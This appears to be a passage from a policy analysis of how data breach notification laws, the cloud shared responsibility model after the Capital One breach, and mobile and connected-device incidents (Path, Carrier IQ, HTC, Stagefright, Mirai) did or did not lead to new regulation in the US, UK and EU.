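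A notification law can also raise the number of complaints even as thefts fall, because someone who gets a letter may check their accounts, find a fraud and report it. This might explain why complaints rose in states without an exemption for low-risk breaches, since companies there must send more letters. Kesari doubts this and suggests that the investigations needed to claim an exemption lead companies to improve their security. Complaint data alone cannot show which explanation is right. Romanosky and colleagues tried to allow for public awareness by counting newspaper articles that mentioned identity theft, and their result held.

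Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found that the laws did not reduce the number or size of breaches, or the later misuse of data. But if the laws also led firms to disclose more of their breaches, the counts could hide a real fall. Romanosky and colleagues chose not to rely on breach counts for this reason.

Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers punish a company after a breach, as companies are supposed to fear. Criminals stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, an American home improvement chain, in 2014. Using one large bank's debit card records, the researchers followed 302 of the chain's stores for 20 weeks around the disclosure. They compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, within three miles with the 114 that did not, reasoning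 that angry customers would leave only if they had somewhere else to go. They found no sign that sales or visits fell more at the stores near a Lowe's.

The study's conclusion that the laws may be ineffective goes further than this evidence allows. The margin of error was nearly 18 per cent either way for sales, but only about 6 per cent for visits. A fall that affected all the stores equally would not show up in the comparison. Cardholders also had little reason to leave, since they were mostly protected from fraudulent charges. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that losing customers will be enough to make retailers improve their security.

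### How California filled the gaps

SB 1386, the 2002 act, required a notice but did not specify its contents, require a copy to be sent to any state authority or set a fixed deadline. Joseph Simitian, by then a state senator, spent several years trying to fix the first two omissions. In *California blazes trail again with enhanced breach alert law*, Kaplan (2011) reports that Governor Schwarzenegger vetoed the update twice. The governor said there was no proof that the extra information would help consumers, and he saw no reason for the attorney general to become a "repository" of notices. There was some evidence for requiring more information in the notices. In a survey by a Berkeley law clinic, 28 per cent of people who received a breach letter did not understand the possible consequences of the breach.

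Senator Simitian's *SB 24* (2011) reintroduced SB 1166, which Schwarzenegger had vetoed the year before. Simitian introduced the new bill in January 2011, and the new governor, Jerry Brown, signed it on 31 August. From January 2012, notices had to include a description of the breach, when it happened, the type of data involved and contact details for the credit agencies. Organisations also had to send the attorney general a copy if a breach affected more than 500 Californians.

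The change of governor probably explains the timing better than any incident does, because the legislature had already passed much the same bill. Schwarzenegger's demand for proof was reasonable in 2010, when the only published estimates covered notification laws as a whole. Kesari's later results suggest that requiring a copy of the notice to go to the attorney general, which Schwarzenegger thought pointless, may have been one of the more useful additions.

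Other amendments required notice in more cases. California added medical information to the data covered, and in 2016 it required notice when a thief takes encrypted data along with the key. The California Consumer Privacy Act later let some victims recover at least $100 per record without proving a financial loss.

California did not set a fixed deadline until 3 October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 446, 23 years after the original act. From January 2026, businesses must notify Californians within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach. Orrick's *California strengthens its data breach notification requirements* (2025) reports that the attorney general's copy is now due within 15 days of the notice to consumers. The bill met little resistance, and LegiScan's *CA SB446* (2025) records an Assembly vote of 74 to 0.

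According to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025), a company may still delay notice under SB 446 for the police or while it works out the scope of a breach, as it could under the 2002 law. The 30 days start only when the company discovers the breach. The deadline applies to businesses but not to state agencies, although a breach at a state data center led to the original law.

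### Did other first laws widen too?

California's law began with a short list of data types and few procedural duties, and the state added to both over more than two decades. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) identifies the same kinds of amendment across the country, with states commonly adding types of data, shortening the deadline for notice and requiring notice to the attorney general.

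Connecticut's 2005 breach notification law required notice only "without unreasonable delay" (Hamilton 2025, *Houston Business and Tax Law Journal*). By 2015 the state had set a limit of 90 days, and it later cut this to 60.

Connecticut changed its law in a typical direction, but it was less typical in changing it at all. Hamilton found that 17 states had a fixed deadline by 2018, one more than Hayes counted. Five had one from the start and 12 added it later. Only about a quarter of the 45 laws that began without a deadline had gained one, though most were more than ten years old. Eight states had also added biometric data, such as fingerprints, to laws that did not originally cover it. A forecaster would have been right to predict that some state would tighten its law, but usually wrong to predict that a particular state would soon make a particular change.

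New laws also became broader because later legislators started from a model with more provisions. Only two of the 43 states that passed laws between 2002 and 2008 included a deadline at first, compared with three of the seven that followed. A state that waited could therefore start with a stricter law than California did.

The European Union only partly fits the pattern. The GDPR extended the telecoms providers' notification duty to nearly every organisation, but it lengthened the deadline and exempted low-risk breaches. Extending a duty to more organisations creates more opponents, so wider coverage may require weaker terms. This possible trade-off is relevant to calls to extend SB 53, California's 2025 law on AI safety incidents, which so far applies to only a few large developers.

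## What did cloud breaches do to the shared responsibility model?

Notification laws like California's leave it to cloud customers to tell people affected by a breach, because providers mostly store data for someone else. Providers divided the work of protecting that data between themselves and their customers, and set out the division in their own documents years before any law bound them directly. The best-known cloud breach, at the American bank Capital One in 2019, did not change that division. A regulator fined the bank, and its provider, Amazon, added a safer setting that customers could choose to use. The laws that now apply directly to providers came later and were prompted more by worry about outages than by stolen data.

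### Who secures what

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes the best-known version of the model. Its *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud and customers responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the software that lets many customers share one physical machine without reaching each other's work. AWS must fix any flaws found in that software, but customers must install fixes for the operating systems they run on rented machines.

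A cloud customer's share of responsibility depends on the service it rents. The *Joint Statement* that US bank regulators issued through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) in April 2020 describes how responsibility is usually divided for the main kinds of service.

| What the customer rents | What the provider secures | What the customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw machines (infrastructure as a service) | Buildings, power, hardware, network and usually the software that divides machines between customers | Operating system, applications, stored data, settings and access |
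| A managed platform (platform as a service) | All of the above, plus the operating system, servers and storage | The applications it runs there, the platform's settings and access |
| Finished software (software as a service) | The application and everything beneath it | Settings for its own users, logins and access |

Cloud customers control access under every type of service. A bank that buys finished software has no servers to maintain, but it still decides which employees can log in and what they can open. The FFIEC holds the bank responsible for protecting its customers' data whichever service it uses.

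AWS can change its published division of security responsibilities by editing a web page, without legislation or its customers' agreement. An archived copy of AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* from March 2019 grouped S3, its file storage service, with rented machines, as services for which customers had to do all the necessary security configuration. The current version groups S3 with services where AWS also runs the operating system and platform, and customers manage their data, encryption choices and permissions. The change probably made little practical difference, since S3 customers never had an operating system to maintain.

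### From a security paper to a condition of sale

The model began in AWS's technical documents. Barr's *Updated*, an undated post on the company's blog, announced a fourth version of its security paper, with ten new pages that included "some discussion of risk management and shared responsibility principles". The post probably dates from 2011 or earlier, because it mentions control objectives under SAS 70, an audit standard that American accountants replaced in 2011. By March 2013, the paper, *Amazon Web Services* (2013), opened with a section headed "Shared Responsibility Environment".

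These papers had no legal force. A later edition, AWS's *Amazon Web Services* (2016), stated that it created no warranties or contractual commitments and that the company's agreements with customers determined who was liable. Customers had to read those agreements, which AWS also wrote, to find out what the company owed them after a breach.

Customers also depended on documents to judge whether AWS was doing its share. In its risk and compliance paper, AWS lists certificates, outside auditors' reports and its own white papers, along with some material available to customers only under a non-disclosure agreement. AWS adds that customers do not tell it how they use and configure its services. Neither side therefore has a full view of the other's security.

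The US government made this paperwork a condition of selling cloud services to federal agencies. In December 2011 the White House budget office set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Providers must meet a list of security controls drawn from government standards, have an accredited outside assessor test them, and keep reporting on their security after an agency approves the service. They must also fill in a matrix showing which controls they will handle and which they leave to the agency, which the government reviews as part of the application. Providers must report security incidents to the government within an hour of identifying them.

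The government created FedRAMP to move agencies to the cloud faster, not in response to a breach. A common approval process saved each agency from repeating the same review. FedRAMP binds only companies that choose to sell to the government, and Congress did not write it into statute until December 2022. Authorisation also did not guarantee that a product's ordinary settings were safe. AWS had been authorised for about six years when an intruder used one of its features against Capital One.

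### The Capital One breach, duty by duty

Capital One, a large credit card issuer, disclosed on 29 July 2019 that an intruder had taken data on about 106 million customers and applicants in the United States and Canada. *I Have Concerns About All Aspects of This* (Daly, 2019) reports that the data included about 140,000 Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers. The intruder, Paige Thompson, had worked for AWS as a systems engineer until 2016.

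Thompson entered through a web application firewall, a program that filters traffic to a website. Capital One had installed it on a rented AWS machine and misconfigured it. She then used server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker tricks a machine into sending requests on the attacker's behalf, including to addresses that outsiders cannot reach. One such address on an AWS machine belongs to the metadata service, which gives programs on the machine temporary credentials for other AWS services. The firewall's credentials had broad permissions, so Thompson could use them to list and copy the bank's stored files. Capital One had encrypted data, but said her access also let her decrypt it.

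The table sorts these failures by the party responsible under AWS's model.

| Duty | Responsible party | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware and the software that divides machines | AWS | No known failure |
| Assessing the risks before moving to the cloud | Capital One | The bank's regulator found no effective process |
| Firewall settings | Capital One | Misconfigured |
| Permissions | Capital One | The firewall could read far more than it needed |
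| Responding to alerts | Capital One | The regulator found this ineffective |
| Design of the metadata service | AWS | It lacked a mandatory protection against SSRF |

Most of the failures were the bank's, and the only one on Amazon's side is disputed. AWS security chief Stephen Schmidt told Senator Ron Wyden, in a reply quoted by SecurityWeek, that SSRF "was not the primary factor in the attack" because the intruder first needed the misconfigured firewall. He is right about the order of events, but that doesn't settle how much each failure contributed. With a stricter metadata service, the same firewall mistake would probably have exposed much less.

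The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020, a little over a year after the disclosure. The fine was about 75 cents for each person affected. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) traced the problem to about 2015, when the bank failed to set up an effective risk assessment before moving its operations to the cloud. It also found that internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses, and that the board had not held managers accountable for some of those the auditors did raise. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. In its announcement, the OCC (2020) said it had given the bank credit for notifying customers and repairing the damage.

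The OCC applied existing information security guidelines and did not name Amazon in the order. Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) describes the penalty as the first significant one against a bank over a data breach. The OCC and the Federal Reserve also ordered the bank and its parent company to improve their controls. The OCC lifted its order in 2022, according to Chase, a few months after a jury convicted Thompson. Capital One also agreed to pay $190 million to settle lawsuits by customers, who had sued Amazon as well.

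### What happened to the request to investigate Amazon

On 24 October 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the FTC to investigate whether Amazon had broken the law against unfair business practices. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a release from Wyden's office, they argued that Amazon "knew, or should have known" that its service was open to SSRF attacks and so shared the blame for the Capital One theft. CIO Dive reports that their main evidence was that Google's and Microsoft's clouds already had mandatory protections and Amazon's did not. They also produced an email as proof that Amazon had known of the risk. According to PubK's *Senators Push for FTC Probe into Amazon Over Capital One*, the senators said Amazon had known since 2014.

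The comparison with rivals was the stronger point because it showed that a safer design was practical. But a product is not necessarily unfair in law because it is less secure than a competitor's. The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers* reports that the FTC confirmed receiving the letter but did not say whether it would investigate. The FTC never announced a case against Amazon over the breach.

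Two members of the House of Representatives had tried a different route in August. Their letter, published by Rep. Nydia Velázquez's office in *Velázquez, Porter Urge FSOC to Oversee Tech Giants* (2019), asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators, to treat AWS, Microsoft and Google like the clearing houses that settle payments between banks. The Federal Reserve could then have examined the three companies and set standards for them. The two members conceded that an error by Capital One had enabled the breach, but argued for oversight because the three companies held 57 per cent of the cloud market and a bank could not quickly switch if its provider failed.

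The letter also described how little regulators could see. That April, Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon site in Virginia under a law that gives them limited powers over banks' suppliers. An Amazon employee accompanied them and let them read certain documents on Amazon's laptops, but they could take nothing away. The request for designation did not succeed, and 14 organisations made the same request two years later.

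### The safer setting came years before the safer default

AWS changed its product before any regulator acted. In November 2019, less than four months after the disclosure, it released a second version of the metadata service, which requires a program to obtain a token before requesting credentials, a step most SSRF attacks cannot complete. According to SecureWorld, AWS had told Senator Wyden that it would scan the internet for customers' firewalls as part of a plan to improve their security.

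However, customers had to turn on the new, stricter version themselves, and the old one kept working. AWS did not make the new version the only choice on newly released types of machine until 2024. It may have waited because a sudden change would have broken existing customers' software that relied on the old version.

Amazon's file storage followed a similar course. S3 folders start out private, but many customers opened theirs to the public by mistake. In 2017 a data firm working for the Republican Party left records on 198 million American voters in a folder anyone on the internet could read. AWS introduced a single switch to block public access in November 2018, and in April 2023 it began applying the block to every new folder. In both cases, a forecaster would have been right to expect safer settings soon after an incident, but several years early in expecting most customers to have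 them.

The FFIEC issued guidance to banks in April 2020, after these product changes and nine months after Capital One's disclosure. It referred to security breaches in the cloud without naming the bank. It told banks to define each side's duties in their contracts, keep an inventory of what they held in the cloud, limit access and test their settings regularly. The FFIEC said the guidance contained no new regulatory expectations, but it did make clear how regulators would apply the old rules. It warned that poor management of cloud risks could be an "unsafe or unsound practice", and the OCC used nearly the same words when it fined Capital One that August.

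### Whose mistake is a misconfiguration?

The best argument for the model is that only the customer knows which of its files are sensitive and which employees need them. A provider that made those decisions would have to inspect its customers' data, which most customers would not accept. Making customers responsible also gives them a reason to hire competent staff. Capital One was a large bank with its own auditors and years to prepare, and most of what the OCC criticised was within its control.

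Misconfiguration is also common. The FFIEC called it a "prevalent cloud vulnerability", and the US National Security Agency had reached a similar judgement in January 2020. Neither gave a count to support this. The most quoted figure is a forecast by the research firm Gartner that customers would be at fault in 99 per cent of cloud security failures through 2025.

Any such figure also depends on how the person counting assigns blame. If an investigator follows the providers' division of duties, every unsafe setting counts as the customer's mistake, even when the product made the mistake easy. Investigators found evidence that Thompson had taken data from more than 30 other organisations, and prosecutors later said she had built a tool to scan AWS for misconfigured accounts. Similar mistakes by dozens of customers suggest that the product's design was partly to blame. Schmidt told Wyden in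 August 2019 that AWS knew of no other noteworthy SSRF attacks on its customers, so the company may not have seen the pattern at the time.

The plan to scan customers' firewalls shows that a provider can detect some mistakes without reading anyone's files, which weakens the argument from knowledge. A reasonable division would leave access decisions with the customer and make the provider responsible for setting safe defaults and warning about dangerous settings it can see. AWS moved towards that arrangement voluntarily when it changed S3 and the metadata service.

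Critics also complain that customers bear risks on the provider's side that they cannot check, a problem that better settings would not fix. The FFIEC acknowledged that some providers limit a bank's ability to run its own security tests, and suggested relying on independent audit reports instead. It also noted that a provider's administrators may be able to read encrypted data if the customer manages its keys through the provider's service. A bank can manage its own keys, but some of the provider's automated protections may then stop working.

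Sometimes the security failure is the provider's. In 2023, hackers whom American officials linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of US government staff. No customer's settings could have prevented this. The State Department noticed only because it paid for a more expensive licence with fuller activity logs. Microsoft then agreed to give more of those logs to its other customers at no extra charge.

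Hidden dependencies are even harder to manage. On 20 October 2025, a fault at an AWS site in northern Virginia disrupted Lloyds Banking Group and the British tax authority, although AWS has run data centres in the United Kingdom since 2016. Computer Weekly's *Government faces questions about why US AWS outage disrupted UK tax office* reports that AWS referred a question about why the tax authority was affected to the tax authority itself. Forrester analyst Brent Ellis said the affected organisations must have depended on the Virginia site in some way. They might have chosen to use it, or software they had bought from another supplier might have relied on it. In the second case, a customer could meet all its responsibilities under the model and still not know about the risk.

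### Laws that reach the provider

European regulators were worried about this kind of dependence before Capital One disclosed its breach, so the breach may have added to the case for a European law but cannot have started it. In April 2019, the European Union's financial supervisors called for legislation to oversee cloud companies that were critical to banks, as Velázquez and Katie Porter pointed out in their letter that August. The European Commission proposed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in September 2020. The EU adopted it in December 2022, and it has applied since January 2025.

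DORA requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors can use these registers to see how many firms rely on the same supplier, which no single bank can see. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the three EU supervisors combined the registers to identify the critical suppliers. They considered each supplier's importance to the financial system, the functions it supported and how easily firms could replace it. They then gave each supplier a chance to object.

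The supervisors named 19 companies on 18 November 2025. The list covers data centre, network and financial technology companies as well as the large cloud providers (Morgan Lewis, *DORA*, 2025). It includes the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with Bloomberg and the telecoms company Orange (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*).

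Supervisors can now demand information from these companies and inspect their premises. If a company refuses, they can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. They can also make recommendations about its security, which the company may decline if it gives reasons. If the risk remains, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. The law gives supervisors much better access than the Federal Reserve's examiners had in Virginia, but much of the enforcement still falls on the customer.

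The British regime also began with outages. Finextra's *UK MPs demand urgent action on bank IT failures* reports that in October 2019, after failures at TSB, Barclays and Visa, a parliamentary committee urged regulators to consider new rules for cloud providers. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 let the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" and let the financial regulators set rules for designated suppliers and investigate them (HM Treasury, 2024). When the regulators proposed the rules in December 2023, they said that fully managing the risks from these suppliers was "beyond the ability of any individual firm", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government puts four cloud providers under watch by financial regulators* (2026). That amounts to an official admission that a contract between one bank and its provider cannot cover all of the risk.

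The rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but by October the Treasury had not designated anyone. On the day of the AWS outage, Meg Hillier, chair of the parliamentary committee, wrote to ask why. Financial Institutions News reports that a Treasury official told MPs the following month that decisions would take about six months once the regulators had supplied a list. In July 2026 the Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The outage may have hurried the decision, but the law, the rules and the selection process were already in place. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that five more companies followed in November, bringing the total to nine. The committee had also asked for the major AI providers to be included, but none of the nine is mainly an AI company.

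Designated companies must follow rules on matters such as cyber resilience, their own suppliers and incident reporting. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains that regulators can publicly censure a company that breaks them, attach conditions to its services or bar it from serving financial firms. A ban would also hurt the banks that depend on the provider, so regulators may be reluctant to impose one.

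The Capital One breach is a poor guide to where laws on cloud providers appeared. The breach, the hearings and the fine all happened in the United States, but Europe and Britain passed the laws, mainly to keep banks running. Those laws put cloud providers under supervision without taking any duties away from the banks that use them. The FCA, a British regulator, tells financial firms that they remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers. A British bank that misconfigured a firewall on a designated provider's machines would therefore have to answer for it much as Capital One did.

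## What did mobile phone and app incidents change?

Between 2011 and 2015, several incidents showed that phones and apps were collecting or exposing far more data than their owners knew. Congress held hearings on some of them but passed no law in response. Apple changed its software, California's attorney general made a voluntary agreement with the app stores, and the FTC used its existing powers against two companies. Laws on the security of phones and other connected devices came years later, mainly in Britain and the European Union, and the phone incidents had little influence on them.

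### A location file and a hidden diagnostic program

On 20 April 2011, the researchers Alasdair Allan and Pete Warden reported in an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly that iPhones kept a running record of locations, going back as much as a year, in an unencrypted file. Any computer the owner had synchronised with the phone also held a copy. Anyone with access to that computer could work out roughly where the owner had been, although nobody showed that anyone had done so.

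Apple (2011) replied a week later that it was not tracking anyone. It said the file listed mobile phone masts and Wi-Fi hotspots around the phone's location, some more than 100 miles away, to help the phone find its position in seconds. But Apple admitted that one bug made phones keep up to a year of this data when seven days was enough, and that another kept the file updating after the owner had switched location services off. This was a security incident even though no one had broken in, because the phones were acting outside the limits their owners had set. Apple released a fix on 4 May, two weeks after the disclosure.

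The revelations prompted a Senate subcommittee to question Apple and Google executives that month, according to eWeek's *Apple, Google Execs Defend Privacy Practices During Senate Hearing*. The subcommittee's chairman, Al Franken, then introduced a bill to require consent before a company collected or shared a phone's location. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 13 December 2012, 19 months after Apple's fix, according to the committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2012). That Congress ended three weeks later without passing the bill. Franken tried again in 2014, and ProPublica's *Location Privacy Protection Act of 2014* lists a hearing that June as the last action.

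The next controversy concerned Carrier IQ, a company whose diagnostic software American phone networks had installed on customers' phones. Late in 2011, Trevor Eckhart, a researcher in Connecticut, showed that the software ran hidden and could log what people did on their phones. The company threatened him with legal action. Richard Blumenthal's office (2011) published a letter in which the senator objected to the software and the company's treatment of Eckhart. BGR's *Carrier IQ Revealed To Be Installed On 26 Million Sprint Phones* reports that Sprint had the software on more than 26 million phones and AT&T on 900,000. Both networks said they used it only to diagnose faults.

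Edward Markey's office said Carrier IQ prompted a House bill that would have required companies to disclose monitoring software and get customers' consent before the software collected anything. Markey introduced the bill on 12 September 2012, less than four months before that Congress ended. ProPublica's *H.R.6377* dates the bill's last major action to 14 September.

### Path and the address book

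In February 2012, a developer in Singapore noticed that Path, a small social network, copied each new user's entire iPhone address book to its own servers. The EFF, an American digital rights group, reported that Path's chief executive at first called this standard industry practice, and that researchers soon found other apps doing much the same. Most of the people whose names, phone numbers and birthdays Path took had never signed up for it.

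Apple's rules for developers already forbade sending users' data without permission, as Creative Bloq's *Apple to enforce opt-in for contact data uploads* points out. But the iPhone's software didn't enforce the rule. An app needed the owner's permission to use the phone's location, but any app could read the address book without asking. Two congressmen wrote to Apple about the difference on 15 February. Apple replied the same day that a future version would require "explicit user approval", according to AFP's *Apple to seek safeguards for iPhone contact lists* (2012). That version, iOS 6, came out in September with prompts for contacts, calendars and photos. Apple could copy its own location prompt, which helps explain why the change took only seven months.

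The FTC settled with Path in February 2013. It alleged that the app took users' contacts even if they had not chosen to search those contacts for friends, and that the company's privacy policy was misleading. Path had to set up a privacy programme and undergo outside assessments every other year for 20 years. It also paid $800,000, but only for collecting personal information from about 3,000 children without their parents' consent. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but a federal law on children's online privacy allows penalties. To predict the fine, a forecaster would have needed to know which statutes allowed one as well as how bad the incident was.

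### California's agreement with the app stores

On 22 February 2012, a week after Apple's promise, California Attorney General Kamala Harris announced an agreement with Amazon, Apple, Google, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and BlackBerry maker Research In Motion. Under the California Attorney General's *Joint Statement of Principles* (2012), the companies would add an optional field to the app submission form where developers could link to a privacy policy, let customers read the policy in the store, and provide a way to report apps that broke the rules. The companies accepted no legal obligations.

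The California Online Privacy Protection Act already required websites to post privacy policies. Harris took the view that it covered apps too, so she did not need the legislature to pass a new law. AppleInsider reports that she first brought the companies together in August 2011, six months before the Path address book story broke, so the incident cannot have started the talks. The outcry may have hurried their last stage.

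The California Department of Justice's *Privacy on the Go* (2013) credited the agreement with an early improvement, citing surveys of popular apps from September 2011 and June 2012. The table gives the share of apps with a privacy policy, as reported in the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Study Results Show App Developers Heed Call for Privacy Policies*.

| Apps | September 2011 | June 2012 |
|---|---|---|
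| Apple, free | 40% | 84% |
| Apple, paid | 60% | 64% |
| Google, free | 70% | 76% |
| Google, paid | 30% | 48% |

The jump in the first row is weak evidence. MediaPost's *Survey* (2012) reports that the earlier survey covered the top ten free and top ten paid apps, so the 40 per cent probably means four apps. That earlier survey found policies in 66 per cent of free apps across all the stores examined. The June survey covered 150 apps in three stores and, according to Inside Privacy, found policies in 69.3 per cent of free apps, which is almost no change. Paid apps improved more, from 33 to 53.3 per cent. Only about a fifth of all the apps showed their policy on the store page, which the agreement was meant to make possible. The companies did not all report carrying out the agreement until October, so June may have been too early to judge.

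Mondaq reports that after the agreement, Harris gave about 100 app makers 30 days to post a privacy policy, then filed the state's first lawsuit of this kind, against Delta Air Lines, all in 2012. The courts dismissed the case because federal law keeps states from regulating airlines' services.

### Why the stores could act quickly

Mobile developers depended on a handful of companies, mainly Apple and Google. There were more than 50,000 developers, with nearly 600,000 apps in Apple's store and another 400,000 in Google's (ZwillGen, 2012). California could write to only a small fraction of them. Apple could enforce a rule without writing to any, because ordinary iPhone owners could install apps only from its store, it reviewed every app before listing it, and each app had to request data through its operating system. Once that system asked users for permission before sharing their address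 books, a developer who ignored the rule received no contacts. Enforcing the same rule by statute would have meant finding each offender and taking it to court.

The prompt also cost Apple little, and Path's conduct had embarrassed the company. Companies are likely to be slower when a rule would cost them money or when the fault is in their business model. Even a well-designed prompt controls only whether an app gets the data. What the developer does with a contact list afterwards still depends on the privacy policy and on someone enforcing it.

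Google moved more slowly on permissions. At the time, its Android system listed everything an app wanted before installation, and the owner had to accept the whole list or do without the app. Android began asking about sensitive data one item at a time, while the app was in use, only in late 2015. Google also had less control over Android phones because other companies built most of them and could alter the software.

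### What HTC did to Android's permissions

HTC, a Taiwanese phone maker, altered Android in ways that let apps get around its permissions. Under Android's rules, an app needed the owner's consent to use the microphone. The FTC's *In the Matter of HTC America Inc* (2013) describes how HTC added its own voice recorder, which had that consent. HTC left out the few lines of code needed to check that other apps using the recorder had consent too, so any app could use it to listen in. Similar mistakes let apps install other software and send text messages, and they affected about 18.3 million phones.

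HTC had also installed Carrier IQ's program on about 10.3 million Android phones, at the request of Sprint and AT&T. The data it gathered, which could include the content of incoming texts, was meant only for the networks. But HTC sent the data through a channel that any app with internet access could read, and it forgot to turn off a testing feature that copied it into the phone's general log. Congress had debated whether the networks should collect such data at all. The FTC had a simpler case against HTC, because no one could defend leaving the data open to other apps.

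The FTC alleged that HTC's poor security was an unfair practice, and that its manuals deceived buyers by telling them Android would warn them before an app got sensitive access. The agency did not need proof that anyone had exploited the flaws, because its statute covers practices likely to cause substantial injury. In *Device Squad* (2013), the FTC called this its first case against a mobile device maker.

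The settlement announced in February 2013 required HTC to issue patches, set up a security programme and submit to independent assessments for 20 years. AFP's *HTC settles US charges of security flaws on devices* (2013) notes that the FTC announced no financial penalty. Each violation of the order could cost HTC up to $16,000, according to the FTC. The order bound only HTC, though other makers could read the complaint as a list of mistakes to avoid.

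### Stagefright and the patches that did not arrive

In July 2015 a researcher at the security company Zimperium disclosed Stagefright, a group of flaws in the part of Android that plays audio and video. An attacker who knew someone's phone number could send a specially made video message and run code on the phone, in some cases before the owner had opened the message. The flaws affected close to a billion devices.

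Google had patches ready but could not send them directly to most Android phones. Each manufacturer had to adapt them to its own models, and mobile networks often tested them before release. Within weeks of the disclosure, Google and Samsung promised monthly security updates, which helped owners of recent models more than owners of older ones. Sheppard Mullin's *Let's Go Crazy* reports that older devices remained vulnerable the following May.

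On 9 May 2016, two American agencies opened inquiries. The FTC ordered eight companies, including Apple, Google and Samsung, to explain how they decided whether to patch a security flaw. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, wrote to six carriers. Its announcement cited the Stagefright flaw, Fortune (2016) reports, and one of the four sections of its letter dealt with that flaw, according to TechNewsWorld. The FTC's announcement named no flaw and described the orders as part of work that had included a 2013 workshop. Stagefright clearly shaped the FCC's questions but may have affected little more than the timing of the FTC's.

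The inquiries led to an FTC report in February 2018. Hunton's *FTC Recommends Steps to Improve Mobile Device Security Update Practices* notes that the report drew on answers from manufacturers and carriers. The FTC recommended that manufacturers "consider" getting updates to users faster and telling them how long support would last. No binding rule on phone updates followed in the United States.

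### Mirai and the British law

In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. It searched the internet for these devices and tried about 60 common factory-set usernames and passwords until one worked. Its operators could then order hundreds of thousands of devices to send traffic to one target at once. On 21 October, such an attack hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people in the United States and Europe could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for several hours.

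No company controlled these devices the way Apple controlled iPhone apps. Dozens of little-known manufacturers made them, often from the same parts and software, and no store could require better security. The owner of a hijacked camera might never notice, and its maker lost nothing when Dyn went down, so neither had much reason to fix the problem. This made the case for a law stronger than it had been with Path.

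California passed a security law for connected devices in 2018. From January 2020, it required manufacturers to include reasonable security features, and one way to comply was to give each device its own password. Congress passed a narrower law in December 2020 that set security standards only for devices that federal agencies buy. One of its sponsors, Senator Mark Warner, had written to regulators about Mirai within days of the attack on Dyn.

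The British government published a voluntary code for makers of connected devices in October 2018 and consulted the following year on making parts of it compulsory. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and the detailed rules took effect on 29 April 2024. They cover smartphones as well as cameras, televisions and speakers, and they impose three main duties:

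- A device may not come with a password that many units share or that someone could easily guess.
- The maker must tell people how to report a security flaw.
- The maker must state how long it will provide security updates.

Observers could have predicted the ban on shared passwords from Mirai, and the phone cases had exposed the other two problems. The FTC had accused HTC of having no process for receiving reports from researchers, and in a 2018 report it had suggested that phone makers consider publishing their support periods. Britain made compulsory what the FTC had only recommended. British officials may not have copied the FTC, since security specialists had long given the same advice. The British rules also let makers choose a short support period as long as they disclose it.

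The Act does not mention any incident, but on the day the rules took effect, the government cited Mirai in a press release as the kind of attack they would help prevent. It also mentioned later attacks on Lloyds and RBS, two British banks. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to £10 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### European rules on updates and reporting

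The European Union went further on phone updates, for a different reason. Its 2023 regulation for phones and tablets is an ecodesign law, like those that limit the energy use of fridges and washing machines. It applies to models that went on sale from 20 June 2025, and requires makers to keep operating system updates free for at least five years after they stop selling a model. Once Google or another developer releases a security update, the phone maker generally has four months to pass it on. The update rules apply to makers "if they provide" updates, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to provide any.

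The regulation is intended to save energy and materials by making devices last longer, and it is not presented as a response to Stagefright or any other security incident. Although it did more than any other law about slow Android patches, someone who had followed only the security debate since 2015 would probably have missed it.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly every product with software that connects to a device or network. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, and the EU adopted it in October 2024. In the memorandum with its proposal, the Commission cited as examples WannaCry, a 2017 worm that disabled Windows computers in about 150 countries, and the 2021 attack through software made by Kaseya, which supplies companies that manage other firms' computers. These examples help explain why the law covers much more than phones and cameras.

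The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as a break-in to the system that builds its updates.

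These triggers would have missed most of the phone incidents. Path's app and Carrier IQ's software worked as their developers intended, and the iPhone location file was a bug that nobody is known to have exploited. The FTC's complaint against HTC described what malicious apps could do with HTC's flaws but did not identify any app that had used them. Mirai would have qualified if the camera makers had learned that criminals were using the cameras' passwords.

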